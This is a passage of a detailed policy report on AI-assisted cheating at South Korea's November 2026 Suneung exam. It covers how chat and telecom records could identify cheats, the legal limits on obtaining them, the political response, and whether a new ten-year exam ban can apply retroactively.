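A company could find the uploads by converting stored images to text and comparing that text, along with typed requests, with the exam questions. An industry source in 최 (2026), *연이은 부정행위 AI업계도 '난감'..."커닝 차단 기능, 현실적으로 어려워"*, says this is possible if the exam authority supplies the questions, but that accuracy can fall when a photo shows only part of the paper or the question arrives as speech. KICE publishes the questions after the exam, so supplying them at that point is easy.

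Hardly anyone outside the exam halls should have the paper until KICE publishes it, so a photo of a full page uploaded at 09:10 means that somebody has copied the paper out of a hall or leaked it. The photo does not yet show which candidate, if any, received an answer.

Location is less useful. An AI company can usually estimate a user's location from their internet address, but searching only for connections near the 1,312 test sites could miss a cheater whose AI runs on a device elsewhere. The top scorer in the tax accountant exam told police that the AI ran on a laptop at his home. If the laptop used an online service, the connection would have come from his home, and a search around the exam halls would have missed him.

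An account may come with a name, an email address, a phone number or a payment card. If it has none of these, investigators can ask the internet provider which customer was using the IP address at the time. They can then compare the name with the list of candidates, although the account holder may be a parent, a friend or someone who sold the equipment.

Investigators would still need evidence that the answers reached the candidate, and the strongest evidence would be the device itself. They could also check whether the candidate's answer sheet has the same mistakes as the model's replies, though the best models make hardly any.

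The question paper can also help. Candidates often write calculations on it, especially in mathematics, so a correct answer to a long problem with no working may support other evidence of cheating. An education ministry official said the authorities could obtain a suspect's old papers if a tip-off was credible (김, 2026, *과거 수능 부정행위도 '추적 조사'*). But the schools that host the exam only have to keep the papers for a year. 박 reports that an official at one regional education office told an opposition lawmaker that 60 to 70% of the papers from November 2025 were probably already gone.

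### Why innocent people would turn up

Officials spoke of uploads made "during exam hours", which is too broad a window for a search. The morning papers became public while candidates were still working on the later ones. Journalists, tutors and researchers then gave them to AI models, as several tests of AI models on the November 2026 papers show. A search of the whole day would flag all of these people.

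Each paper therefore needs its own time limit, which should end when KICE publishes it. Candidates with disabilities complicate this a little. Someone with 1.7 times the usual time for the Korean paper would finish at 10:56:

80 minutes × 1.7 = 136 minutes.

If the exam paper is already public by 10:50, an upload at that time could come from someone cheating in one of these rooms or from a tutor.

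Typed questions are harder to tie to cheating than photos. An industry source told 최 that the same questions can appear in collections of past papers and in study material. The Korean language paper uses published poems and novels, and KICE deliberately links many of its questions to workbooks from EBS, the public education broadcaster. If the search only compares passages, a 16-year-old at home who asks an AI model about one of those poems at 09:10 could look like a cheat. Comparing the wording of the new questions and answer options would remove most of these false matches.

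Even a very accurate search can produce more false matches than real ones, because real cheats are rare. Suppose people in South Korea sent five million requests to AI services during the Korean paper, and the search wrongly flagged one in 100,000. That would give 50 false matches. If there were also six real cheats and the search found them all, only 11% of the matches would be real:

6 ÷ (6 + 50) ≈ 0.11.

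These numbers are invented, but they show why a match isn't enough for an accusation. Comparing the accounts with the list of candidates would help a lot. Only about one South Korean in 94 was registered for the exam, so perhaps one or none of the 50 innocent accounts would belong to a candidate. But the comparison would miss any cheater who used someone else's account.

### What the records can't show

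Phone companies and AI companies hold different pieces of the evidence:

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber details | Phone company | Who signed the contract | Who was holding the phone |
| Connection records | Phone company | When a device communicated, and sometimes roughly where | What the user asked |
| Chat records | AI company | The question, the answer, the time and the account | Who read the answer |
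| The device | The suspect | Photos, messages and how the equipment worked | Possibly nothing, if it is damaged or gone |

Together, these records are much stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If a phone sends data from a school at 09:10 and an AI service receives page three of the exam paper in the same second, coincidence is unlikely. But 윤 points out that the phone may be in another person's name, the AI account may be borrowed, and the candidate may get rid of the device after the exam.

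Some records also disappear before anyone looks for them. Under Article 41 of the enforcement decree of the Protection of Communications Secrets Act, telecom companies have to keep internet logs for three months. The top scorer in the tax accountant exam cheated in the April and July stages and confessed in mid-November, when the companies no longer had to keep the logs from either stage.

The science ministry is therefore considering extending the period to one year, 정 (2026) reported on 30 November in 전자신문's *정부, 인터넷 로그기록 보관 1년 연장 검토*. A one-year period would have covered both stages of the tax accountant exam, but not the Suneung of 13 November 2025, because those logs would have expired on 13 November 2026, two days before the confession. Under the current rule, logs from the latest Suneung should last until about 19 February 2027. If someone reports a cheat on 19 January, the last day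 for the reward, investigators would have about a month to request the logs.

The extension would apply to telecom companies and would not make AI companies keep chats for longer. AI companies set their own retention periods, which also vary with account type and settings. A normal chat often stays in the user's history until the user deletes it, so records from older exams may still exist. OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. If the same period applied in November 2026, a chat that a user deleted on exam day would be gone by 19 December, eight days after the results came out.

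Investigators who wait for a suspicious score therefore have little time to obtain records. Asking the companies early to preserve matching records would help more than the proposed disclosure law, because the law could not recover data a company has already deleted.

Other records never reach the four companies. According to 윤, the government's arrangement reportedly leaves out Chinese AI services. The best Chinese models did nearly as well as American ones on the November 2026 papers, so a cheater would lose few marks by using one instead. A model that runs on the user's device may leave no record with any company, in which case investigators would need to find the device.

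### Warrants and data held abroad

Even if an AI company is willing to help, the law may bar it from handing over a user's chats. South Korea's constitution protects privacy and the secrecy of communications, and generally requires a judge's warrant for a search or seizure. Police need a court's permission to get connection records from a phone company. They need a search warrant to get the content of stored chats, and the Criminal Procedure Act allows one only if there are grounds to suspect a crime and the material is connected to the case.

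The government could meet the first of these conditions fairly easily in a serious case. Lee wrote that asking AI for answers and submitting them amounts to obstructing official duties or business. The education ministry can void a result without a criminal case, but it can't get a warrant itself, so it has to involve the police to see someone's chats.

The Personal Information Protection Act also limits what a company can volunteer. A company may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for, unless the user agrees or the law provides an exception. The Act has an exception for criminal investigations, but it covers only data held by public institutions. A private AI company would need some other legal basis, which is probably the main thing the disclosure law could add. That law would still have to comply with the constitution, so it couldn't simply let a ministry's letter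 replace a judge's approval.

Most of the companies are likely to be American, so US law would also apply. It generally bars online services from giving the contents of users' communications directly to a foreign government, and it probably covers chatbots as well. Some countries, including Britain and Australia, have agreements with the United States that let their authorities request data directly from companies. South Korea had no such agreement as of 2025. It usually sends a request to the US Department of Justice under a legal assistance treaty that took effect in 1997, and an American judge then has to approve a warrant.

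A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. At that pace, the answer to a request sent on 20 November 2026 would arrive in September 2027, about half a year after the suspect started university. Officials are also unlikely to handle exam cheating before murder and terrorism cases.

Companies may voluntarily give a foreign government account details and login times, which US law protects less strictly than the contents of chats. The first useful information they provide is therefore more likely to be a name than a photo of the exam paper. South Korea could use the name and its own evidence to search the suspect's home or devices, where the chats may still be available.

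A Korean disclosure law could impose fines on companies that refuse to comply. This would give the government more influence over companies that do business in the country, but it could also force them to choose between breaking Korean law and breaking American law. The four companies' general promise to cooperate doesn't resolve this conflict.

### One suspect or every user

박 describes a targeted plan. An investigation would start with a tip-off or an unusual result, and investigators would ask for AI records only after identifying a suspect. The government would not look through every candidate's records. But two days after the exam, 김 (2026), in *수능 끝나도 'AI 부정행위' 추적*, still reported a plan to check all exam-paper photos uploaded during the exam, as Lee had ordered.

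Under a targeted request, police tell a judge why they suspect a particular candidate and ask for that person's chats from 19 November. Under a sweep, they ask a company who uploaded the exam paper. The company has to search all its users' AI requests, or at least those of users in South Korea, even if it reports only the matches.

South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on a similar problem in 2018. In a vote-buying investigation, prosecutors had obtained the records of more than 600 people whose phones had used a certain mobile mast around the time of a party event. The court found the law too permissive because it let investigators collect data on many uninvolved people whenever they thought it necessary. Parliament tightened the law in 2019, and investigators now generally have to show that other methods would be difficult. There are exceptions for certain crimes, including those committed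 using telecommunications.

AI-assisted cheating might fall under that exception, so police may be able to get records of the phones that connected near an exam hall. The case still suggests that searching chats could face legal problems, because chats reveal far more than a phone's presence near a mast.

American courts have struggled with the same question. After an arson attack on a Denver house killed five people in 2020, police asked Google who had searched for its address in the days before. Google's answer led them to the suspects. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not endorse such searches in general. An exam question entered at 09:10 is as specific a search term as the address was, but cheating is a much less serious crime than a fatal arson.

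### The case for a search, and the case against

A search of a company's records is easiest to justify when someone cheats alone, because those records may be the only evidence apart from the equipment. The search can also be narrow, because it looks for particular questions over a particular 80 minutes. Software that checks whether a request contained a Suneung question poses little risk to honest users who asked about other things that morning.

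The threat of a search may also deter cheating. An industry source told 윤 that the announcement alone would discourage some attempts, though no technology could prevent them all. This is plausible, since candidates can't know which records will still exist in a month. 이데일리's *챗GPT로 수능 풀면 사후 적발?* (2026) reported the companies' promise two days before the exam, which gave candidates some time to consider it. But the effect will fade if the government announces a search every year and never finds anyone.

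The main objection is that people tell AI models things they would not tell their families, and a company that can search all its users' chats for an exam question can also search them for a protest slogan or a question about abortion. Once the tool and the legal duty exist, other agencies will want to use them. Lee had already asked for the duty to cover national licensing exams, and HRDK alone runs hundreds of these, so an exception made for one day in November would soon have become routine.

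Companies have their own reasons to resist. A source at a generative AI company told 최 that looking for cheating as it happens could amount to constant collection and monitoring of personal data. Searching afterwards is less intrusive because it can use records the company already has. But the company would have to keep more data for longer for such searches to work reliably.

Longer storage also gives hackers more to steal, which is one objection to keeping internet logs for a year. In 2025 a breach at SK Telecom, the largest mobile carrier, exposed SIM data on about 23 million customers. Storing the logs of everyone who uses the internet in South Korea would be a disproportionate way to catch a few exam cheats, although police could also use the logs in other investigations.

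A reasonable compromise would be for the companies to run the comparison themselves and first tell the authorities only how many strong matches they found. Police could then ask a judge for access to the accounts that uploaded full-page photos before the paper became public. If there were no such matches, the companies would not disclose any names. They would still have to search everyone's uploads, so this would need a clear law, but it would expose far fewer innocent people than handing over "all records".

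### Switching off photos, as in China

During China's national college entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2025, several Chinese AI companies suspended features that let users ask about a photo. They included Tencent, which runs the chatbot Yuanbao, and Moonshot AI, which runs Kimi. Users who sent a picture of a question during exam hours got a message saying the service was unavailable to protect the fairness of the exam.

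Unlike searching records, this works before a cheater gets an answer, and it doesn't require the company to identify anyone or keep any data. It also avoids most false matches, because the rule applies to everyone and doesn't involve accusing anyone.

People who aren't taking the exam lose a useful feature for several hours, including university students, office workers and blind people who use AI to describe their surroundings. In China, some students complained that they couldn't use the chatbots for their own work, and one wrote of having to go back to ChatGPT. A cheater could also switch to ChatGPT, or describe the question in words.

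South Korea does not seem to have pressed the companies for a similar suspension. 박 reports that the Chinese approach was considered impossible in South Korea and cites Bae's remark that a filter for one country would be difficult, but mentions no formal request that a company refused.

Calling a one-day suspension "impossible" is probably too strong, because companies already vary their services by country and could switch off image uploads for South Korean users without a new model. But the South Korean government has less influence over American companies than Beijing has over Chinese ones. China also blocks many foreign AI services, so its domestic companies cover much more of the market. If the four companies suspended image uploads in South Korea, users could still turn to Chinese services or privately run models, or make themselves appear to be in another country.

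A filter that blocks only the actual exam questions would spare most honest users, but the companies would need the questions before the exam started. KICE keeps the question setters in isolation to stop the questions from getting out, and sending the paper to several foreign companies would create a new way for it to leak. KICE could send each paper when candidates open it, but the companies would then have to update their filters within minutes. To search their records after the exam, the companies can download the published paper.

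## What did the government and the ruling party agree on 18 November, and what did the opposition want?

The government needed the National Assembly, where the Democratic Party has the majority, to approve a disclosure law for AI companies, a longer exam ban and legal immunity for proctors. It presented its plans to the party on the morning of 18 November, less than a day before the Korean paper.

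### What such a meeting can decide

The meeting was a party-government consultation. Under a standing directive of the prime minister, ministries consult the ruling party on bills and major policies, and the prime minister and the party leader meet in person on important matters. These consultations are meant to prevent ministers from announcing a law that the ruling party's lawmakers then refuse to pass.

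The agreement is a political promise. The cabinet can immediately use powers it already has, such as sending more staff to schools. But a change in the law must pass a committee and the full Assembly before the president promulgates it. A majority party can usually win these votes, but the process takes time. On 24 November, six days after the meeting, floor leader Han Byung-do was still announcing dates for the first committee stages of the ban bill, as 이 reports.

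### Requests and promises

According to 이, Kim Min-seok and Han Byung-do were due to attend for the party, and Prime Minister Han Sung-sook and Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin for the government, along with Choi In-ho, the president's senior secretary for political affairs. The party held no public leadership meeting that day so that the consultation would be its main message.

The prime minister opened by acknowledging that people doubted whether the measures would work and feared they would only make candidates more anxious. She asked the party for a law allowing exam bans of up to ten years, and asked it to seriously consider applying the law to the next day's exam.

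Kim agreed to both. 박 reports that he also promised a legal basis for cancelling the admission of cheats discovered later and prosecuting them. He had been less firm on 16 November, when he spoke of a ban of five to ten years, according to 김 (2026), in *與 “부정행위 응시제한 10년”… 野 “뒷북 행정… 수능 연기 검토해야*.

Kim also promised action against people who made or spread false information that caused needless anxiety. This was understandable after a week of online confessions and rumours. But honest complaints about the new rules also made people anxious, and it is unclear how the party would have distinguished them from false information.

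In return, the party asked the government for thorough checks, tighter supervision and zero tolerance, most of which the government had announced the day before.

### The results

| Status after the meeting | Commitment | Could it affect the exam on 19 November? |
|---|---|---|
| Already announced, now confirmed | Checks for smart glasses and tiny cameras, bags in the corridor, metal detectors, about 8,400 extra staff | Yes |
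| Already announced, now confirmed | Phone alert to find hidden phones | Yes |
| Already announced, now confirmed | Cooperation with phone carriers and AI companies | Wi-Fi shutdown yes, AI records only afterwards |
| Already announced, now confirmed | Help for proctors with lawsuits, and an immunity clause | Help yes, immunity no |
| Already announced, now confirmed | Ten-year exam ban | No, except as a threat |
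| New | Expulsion of cheats from university, with limits on readmission | No, except as a threat |
| New | Legal basis for cancelling admission | No, except as a threat |
| New | Duty on AI companies to disclose requests for exam answers | No, except as a threat |
| New | A government task force and a party special committee | No |
| Only under review | Reward for reports of cheating | Only as a threat |
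| Only under review | Extra exam time after a disruption | Yes, if the ministry decided in time |

All the physical measures against cheating the next morning were therefore in place or on their way before the party and the government met. Proctors would have checked glasses and put bags in the corridor even without the meeting.

The Assembly had not passed the new penalties when the exam's Korean section began, so the old ones still applied, including the one-year ban. 배 (2026), in *당정 “수능서 AI커닝 시 형사 처벌, 입학 취소, 응시제한 10년”*, describes a "one strike" ban starting with this exam, but that was still only an intention. The commitments could therefore only change what students tempted to cheat expected to happen later. Those students couldn't be sure that the Assembly wouldn't apply the ban to them retroactively, and that possibility may have frightened a nervous 18-year-old nearly as much as a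 law.

Lee Hye-sook, who was responsible for higher education policy at the education ministry, said the ban would be much less likely to violate the constitution if it had a clear legal basis and defined precisely who it covered.

Extra time was the only item under review that the ministry could probably have settled overnight, because it required an instruction to proctors rather than a new law. President Lee estimated that removing a candidate would take two or three minutes, but opposition leader Jang Dong-hyuk argued that the candidate might refuse to leave and disrupt the room for 20 or 30 minutes, as 박 reports. If 30 minutes were lost during the Korean paper, making them up would have used the whole break before mathematics. A struggle that long seems unlikely, but with 1,312 test sites the ministry needed a rule for it.

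### Expulsion and readmission

Reports of the meeting differ on which students the expulsion plan would cover. 박 describes students who cheat in the Suneung, get into university and are found out later, who would lose a place they gained by cheating. 한 describes repeat takers, including students already at one university who sit the exam again to get into a better one. If expelled, these students would lose a place they may have earned honestly in an earlier year.

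There is a practical reason to include the second group. A ten-year exam ban is a heavy penalty for someone with no university place, but without expulsion, a student who is already enrolled could cheat, get caught and still graduate on time. Expulsion can't affect repeat takers who aren't enrolled anywhere.

The limit on readmission would stop a university from expelling a student to satisfy the public and then taking them back a year later. The commitment did not specify how long the limit would last or whether it would cover other universities.

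Lee Hye-sook said universities could already discipline students under their own rules for causing public controversy. The ministry also wanted a law to make sure the penalty worked in practice. This seems right, because "public controversy" is a vague reason for expelling someone, and two students who cheated in the same way could get different penalties because one case reached the newspapers.

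### Two task forces, and several others

The government promised to set up a task force after the exam on cheating at the Suneung and the fairness of national exams in general. The ruling party promised a special committee on AI-assisted cheating to support the task force, which was due to start on 24 November. On the same day, Han Byung-do announced a task force of the party's lawmakers under Ko Min-jung, the party's senior member on the education committee. He said recruitment and licensing exams mattered too, because people's livelihoods depend on them. The confession that started the crackdown concerned a licensing exam.

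By then the police, the prime minister, the presidential office and the education ministry each had a team too. Counting the party's, that makes six or seven groups in nine days, depending on whether the lawmakers' task force replaced the special committee. Their jobs differed somewhat, but teachers and candidates could hardly know which one to ask about the rules.

### "What has the ministry been doing?"

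The People Power Party mainly complained that the government had acted too late. Proctors had caught people with AI glasses in other exams since May, and Jang said his party had pressed the education ministry for countermeasures from the first day of the Assembly's annual audit. "What has the ministry been doing all this time?" he asked on 17 November, in a post that 박 reports. Choi Eun-seok, a party spokesman, accused the government of cramming for the exam at the last minute.

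The dates largely support this. The first publicly known case was on 10 May, 193 days before the Suneung, but the government announced most of its measures in the last four days. KICE did add smart glasses to its list of banned items in October. The early cases involved glasses, whereas the tax accountant used a hidden camera, so a faster response in the summer might have produced little more than better checks of glasses. But it would also have left time to buy detectors, train proctors and ask the Assembly for search powers, all of which would have helped against cameras too.

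On 20 November, Ko Min-jung of the ruling party said that the ministry had done its best and got a result but had missed the crucial time to act, and that the minister had only fed people's anxiety (박). Her criticism carries more weight than Jang's because she had every reason to defend her party's government.

Much of that anxiety came from the education committee's meeting on 16 November, where Choi Kyo-jin admitted that he probably couldn't catch a cheat himself. 박 reports that the Assembly's broadcast picked up one lawmaker groaning that it was driving them mad. Choi Eun-seok fairly replied that the public wanted the state to take responsibility for the exam and had not asked about the minister's personal abilities. The minister's admission was useful to lawmakers deciding whether proctors needed better equipment, but potential cheats also learned from it that he did not expect to catch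 them.

After the consultation, the opposition also mocked the self-styled "AI government" for its conventional response, according to 최. Stickers on buttons are low-tech, but a sticker over a lens works regardless of which AI model the camera uses.

### Should the exam have been postponed?

On 16 November, Jang urged the government to consider delaying the exam. He argued that catching smart glasses would not stop someone with a tiny camera, that there could be confusion in the test halls and that lawsuits could follow. He wrote that an exam that could not guarantee fairness should not go ahead unless the government had measures that would reassure candidates.

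His own party didn't back him. Its chief spokesman said postponement was not the party's official position and would require its lawmakers to agree. Lee In-seon, the party's senior member on the education committee, told the minister that it was too late for a delay. 박 reports that she asked him to do everything people could do this year, even if technical detection had to wait until 2027.

Lee Ki-in, leader of the small Reform Party, wanted the government to re-enact the real cheating methods at once and test whether its measures caught them. Lee said the exam should go ahead on time if the government could guarantee fairness soon, and otherwise be postponed along with the admissions calendar. The party's floor leader, Chun Ha-ram, went further and demanded an outright delay to allow time for metal detectors and searches of belongings (이).

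Choi Kyo-jin answered that a delay could cause greater confusion. The vice minister gave more specific reasons, including that the question setters were in isolation and the papers were already on their way to schools. On exam day, Jang called "greater confusion" an excuse. According to 이데일리, he said the government had delayed the exam by a week after the Pohang earthquake without any confusion.

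The earthquake struck the south-eastern city of Pohang on 15 November 2017, the day before that year's exam. The government moved the exam to 23 November, kept the question setters in isolation for another week and had police guard the papers. That delay weakens the logistical argument, because the authorities had managed a later and more sudden change. But "no confusion" is an exaggeration, because some candidates had already thrown away their books and universities had to reschedule their own tests.

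The larger difference is that a week was enough in 2017 for engineers to inspect damaged schools and officials to find replacements, while in 2026 nobody had shown that one or two weeks would be enough to equip every site and change the law on searches. A delay would also have given potential imitators of the tax accountant more time to prepare than the four days they had with the exam on its original date.

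A week's delay would have helped most with ordinary preparation. Teachers could have had proper training, regions could have bought the same stickers, and candidates would have known which pencil to bring. It is doubtful that this justified making half a million people wait another week, particularly because nobody knew how many cheats the better preparation would catch. The Reform Party's test would have been a good way to find out. It needed only a few volunteers and an empty classroom, and the government could have run it without moving the exam.

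The dispute may also have affected how the government behaved. At an opposition forum on 23 November, a writer of mock exams said talk of postponement had made officials wary of spreading alarm, so they stressed stability and missed the moment to act (김, 2026, *12년 공부하고 잠재적 범죄자"⋯수험생·학부모 '늑장 대응' 분노*). This complaint doesn't fit the dates well, because most of the lost time came before anyone had suggested a delay. Jang and the Reform Party made their calls on 16 November, and the government announced its largest package the next day.

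### The opposition's own bill

On 17 November the People Power Party proposed a special law on cheating in national exams. 이 gives the main points:

- Anyone who cheated with electronic or communication devices would face up to five years in prison, with no option of a fine.
- Cheats would lose the result and could not sit any civil service or national licensing exam for ten years.
- People who supplied or arranged equipment, leaked questions or merely attempted to cheat would face the same punishment.
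- The state would confiscate the equipment and any profits.
- Test sites would get detection equipment, with a legal basis and a budget for it.

The prison term would mainly prevent judges from imposing only a fine, since obstruction of business already carries up to five years in prison. Judges could still suspend a short sentence, and probably would for many teenagers with no criminal record.

The opposition's wider ban would be much harsher than the government's. A 19-year-old caught cheating in the Suneung could still become an estate agent or a civil servant through the usual exams under the government's plan, but would have to wait until 29 under the opposition's. The wider ban would deter people who care more about a career than a university place, but it is severe for someone who tried to cheat and failed.

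The detection equipment is probably the most useful part, because the higher penalties in both parties' plans deter only people who expect to get caught.

The bill, like the government's legal promises, came too late for the November exam. On 17 November the party said its framework was more or less ready. Six days later its spokesman was still saying that it would offer further ideas, with no date set, according to 이. By late November, the Assembly's education committee had begun reviewing tougher penalties for cheating in the Suneung (이).

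### The attempt to remove two ministers

The People Power Party also said it would seek the dismissal of Han Sung-sook and Choi Kyo-jin as soon as the exam was over, and would move to impeach them if Lee refused. Lim Lee-ja, the party's policy chief, complained that Han's televised address did not explain how supervision of the tax accountant exam had failed or apologise for the failure. She also raised an unrelated dispute over a special prosecutor law, saying the government acted very quickly to shield the president but did nothing for candidates.

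The plan had little chance of succeeding. As 박 notes, a third of the Assembly's members can propose a dismissal motion, but a majority has to approve it. In the 300-seat Assembly, that means 100 members to propose a motion and 151 to pass it. The People Power Party won 108 seats in 2024, so it could propose a motion but needed dozens of votes from other parties to pass it. Even a successful motion is only a recommendation to the president. Impeaching a minister requires the same majority, and the Constitutional Court then has to uphold it.

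Choi Kyo-jin left without a vote after he offered his resignation on 22 November and Lee accepted it within about an hour (이데일리). The next day Jeong Jeom-sig, the opposition's floor leader, said replacing one minister was not enough. He demanded that Lee also dismiss Han and apologise to candidates, their parents and the public, saying the final responsibility lay with the president (이).

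## Can a ten-year ban apply to an exam that has already been taken?

When the government announced a ten-year exam ban on 17 November, the Higher Education Act still set the ban at one year. Jung (2026), in *CSAT anti-cheating measures draw more ridicule than reassurance*, pointed out the day before the 19 November exam that applying the longer ban to anyone who cheated that year would need a thorough legal review.

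### Three levels of cheating

Han Jeong-ae, a Democratic Party lawmaker, introduced a bill to amend the Act on 18 November. The Assembly's Education Committee passed a version on 2 December that divides violations into three levels, as 오 (2026), in *‘수능 부정행위 시 10년간 응시 제한’ 법안 국회 교육위 통과*, describes:

| Level | Conduct | Result | Exam ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Using a device during the exam to photograph or send questions or answers, or to exchange information needed for an answer | Void | Ten years |
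| Serious | Sitting the exam for someone else, or having someone else sit it | Void | Ten years |
| Serious | Leaking questions before their release, or obtaining or using leaked questions | Void | Ten years |
| Other | Simple possession of a communication device, and similar violations | Void | One year |
| Minor | Ignoring a proctor's instructions, and other acts that a presidential decree lists | Void | None |

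Under the bill, serious cheating with a device includes using AI to get information needed for an answer, whether or not the AI's answer is right. Without this explicit wording, a defence lawyer could have argued that someone who asks a model on their own device is not "exchanging" information with anybody.

The cabinet can add equivalent acts to the serious level by decree. This would let the government respond to a new cheating method without waiting for the Assembly, but candidates can't learn from the Act alone what carries a ten-year ban.

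The ban starts in the year after the exam. Three invented candidates from November 2026 show how the levels work:

- One photographs a mathematics question with a hidden camera, but the connection fails and no answer arrives. Photographing the question is enough for the serious level. The ban covers the exams from 2027 to 2036, so an 18-year-old could next sit the Suneung at 29, in November 2037.
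- Another forgets a phone in a coat pocket, and it rings during the Korean history paper. Investigators find nothing from the exam on it. This is simple possession, and the candidate could next sit the exam in November 2028.
- A third keeps writing after the bell although the proctor has told everyone to stop. If the decree treats this as minor, the candidate loses the whole result but can try again in November 2027.

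Forgotten phones may be the most important case because they are much more common than hidden cameras. Under the October rules, a candidate who had a device but did not use it lost their exam result but was not banned. The bill would add a one-year ban, unless the decree moves harmless cases into the minor level. The public debate was almost entirely about the ten-year ban, but more candidates are likely to notice this change.

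Whether a candidate is banned for one year or ten depends on evidence of use. 박 (2026), in *AI 수능 부정 ‘10년 응시 제한’ 3주 내 입법해야 가능*, lists proving the intent of people caught with smart devices among the main problems left after the exam. A candidate who wipes a phone before handing it over could get the one-year ban, while one who cooperates could get ten years.

### University tests and help for proctors

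The bill extends the rules to entrance tests that universities set themselves, such as essay tests, according to *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과* (조, 2026). In July, the cabinet had already approved new grounds for cancelling the admission of people who took these tests by improper means such as collusion. The education ministry's announcement of that change did not mention AI.

A ban is harder to enforce for university tests than for the Suneung, because KICE has one list of candidates for one exam a year, while each university registers its own applicants. Universities would need a way to learn of bans imposed elsewhere, and the rules would have to state whether someone who cheats at one university may sit another's test.

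The bill gives proctors legal advice and representation if their work against cheating leads to a complaint, a criminal accusation or a lawsuit, unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This is less than the immunity clause the government and the ruling party promised on 18 November, because a parent could still sue a teacher. But the teacher would no longer have to find and pay a lawyer alone, which was a large part of what proctors feared.

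### Three weeks in the Assembly

The subcommittee that examines education bills approved the amendment on 30 November, and the full Education Committee approved it two days later. Both left it to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to decide whether the ban could apply to earlier exams. That committee checks bills from other committees for legal consistency before the full Assembly votes. The Korea Herald's *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-yr ban for cheating* (2026) describes these remaining steps.

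The judiciary committee passed the bill on 8 December, according to *수능 중대 부정행위 '10년 응시 제한' 법안, 법사위 통과* (나, 2026). As of that evening, the bill still needed a vote in the full Assembly. Han Byung-do, the ruling party's floor leader, had promised to pass it in the regular session, which had one day left because the law limits it to 100 days from 1 September. The party could also call an extra session.

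The new ban still needed a vote and the president's signature, so it was very unlikely to be in force by results day, 11 December. This made the ministry's plan for the timing of penalties important.

Reports differ on whether the ban is a fixed ten years or up to ten. 이데일리's *수능 부정행위 적발되면 최대 10년 응시 제한…AI 활용도 포함* (2026) uses "up to", as the prime minister did when she asked for the law. 오 and 조 write that the Education Committee's version sets a fixed ten years for every serious case. "Up to" may refer to the highest of the three levels.

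### The case against applying it to 19 November

Lawyers objected to the retroactive part of the plan as soon as the exam was over. 강 (2026), in *수능 부정행위 '10년 응시 제한' 딜레마⋯소급 적용에 위헌 논란*, reports their view that the constitution hardly allows it. The simplest version of the argument goes like this:

1. The state may not punish an act more harshly than the law allowed when the person committed it.
2. A ten-year exam ban is a punishment.
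3. Anyone who cheated on 19 November did so while the law set the ban at one year.
4. So the state may not give them a ten-year ban.

Hardly anyone disputes that punishment cannot be retroactive. Article 13 of the constitution protects people from prosecution for acts that were not crimes at the time, and the same principle rules out increasing a sentence afterwards. In 2021, the Democratic Party wanted to apply new penalties retroactively to employees of the state housing corporation LH, whom the public suspected of buying land with inside information. Jang reports in *Ruling Party Raises Retroactive Application in LH Scandal* that experts warned that creating or increasing punishments after the fact would violate the constitution. The Assembly passed tougher penalties that year but did not apply them to past deals.

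It is much less clear that an exam ban is a punishment in this sense. The Constitutional Court looks at what a measure does to a person. In 2012 it allowed the state to put ankle monitors on sex offenders whose crimes predated the monitoring law, because it saw the monitors as a way to protect the public. In 2017 it rejected a retroactive rule that lengthened workhouse detention for people who did not pay large fines, because the detention was much like prison. An exam ban does not lock anyone up and restricts daily life far less than an ankle monitor does, so the government would probably win this point.

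Even if the ban does not count as punishment, the government would still have a problem, because the court also limits retroactive laws that do not punish. It generally forbids laws that change the consequences of something already finished, except in exceptional cases, such as when people had reason to expect the change or the public interest is overwhelming. It generally allows laws that affect something still going on, after weighing people's trust in the old law against the public interest.

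In 2011 the court accepted the "overwhelming interest" argument for a law confiscating property that collaborators had acquired under Japanese colonial rule. Punishing a handful of exam cheats hardly seems comparable. Much therefore depends on whether their cases were finished when the exam ended.

### The ministry's answer

The education ministry argues that the cases are still open. An official told 강 that whether to void a cheat's result and how long to ban them are separate decisions that need not be made at the same time. The ministry planned to settle the results by 11 December, because other candidates' scores and admissions depend on them. It would decide the bans later, and thought it might be able to impose ten years if the new law was in force by then. The official said 11 December was "not the deadline" for the ten-year ban.

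Han Jeong-ae had written her bill to fit this approach. It covered people who cheated in the 2026 exam and received the outcome of their review after the law took effect, so the ban depended on a future event. The Education Committee instead applied the law to cheating discovered from 19 November onwards. That rule is simpler to explain but more obviously retroactive, since a proctor could have discovered the cheating weeks before the law existed.

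A statute also supports the government's position. Under the Framework Act on Administration, authorities normally base a sanction on the law at the time of the violation, but another law can make an exception, and the bill's supplementary provisions do so. The exception removes the conflict with the Framework Act, but it can't remove any conflict with the constitution, which ranks above both.

Critics answer that the date of a letter doesn't change when somebody cheated. Everything that makes the candidate liable had happened by the evening of 19 November, and the candidate can't go back and hand in an honest paper. If a later decision were enough to apply a new penalty, the government could avoid the rule against retroactive laws whenever it liked by waiting until the Assembly had raised the penalty. Candidates have the strongest interest in a quick decision, but they would depend on the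 office that makes it. The critics seem right about this.

A better defence is that test-takers had been warned. By the time the exam started, the prime minister had gone on television to announce the ten-year ban, and a lawmaker had introduced the bill. Someone who still cheated can hardly have counted on a ban of only one year. The court's exceptions leave some room for changes that people had reason to expect.

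The televised warning makes the ban less unfair to people who heard it, but doesn't clearly make it lawful. An announced penalty can still change or fail in the Assembly, as the sum offered for tip-offs changed within days. If a televised address were enough to fix the penalty, ministers could in effect legislate without the Assembly.

The retroactive clause would also achieve little for the exam of 19 November. The ministry counted six serious cases, and even without the clause those candidates would lose their results, miss the 2027 exam and risk prosecution. Investigators may find more cheats, but the clause cannot deter people who have already cheated. The government may want to keep its word so that people believe its next threat, but that is a fairly weak reason to risk losing in the Constitutional Court.

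### Exams before November 2026

The clause on earlier exams is harder to defend. According to 조, the bill would allow the ten-year ban for cheating at exams such as those of November 2024 and 2025, if the cheating was discovered after 19 November 2026. None of those candidates had been warned. The ministry also can't say that their cases were still open when the law changed, because nobody had opened a case against most of them.

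There is a real gap for the clause to fill, though. The old ban covers only the year after the exam. Someone who cheated in November 2025 would have been barred from the exam of November 2026, which has already taken place. If the new ban also runs from the year after the exam, a discovery in December 2026 would have these effects:

| Exam with cheating | Years of the old ban | Years of the new ban | Future exams missed, old and new |
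|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2025 | 2025–2034 | 0 and 8 |
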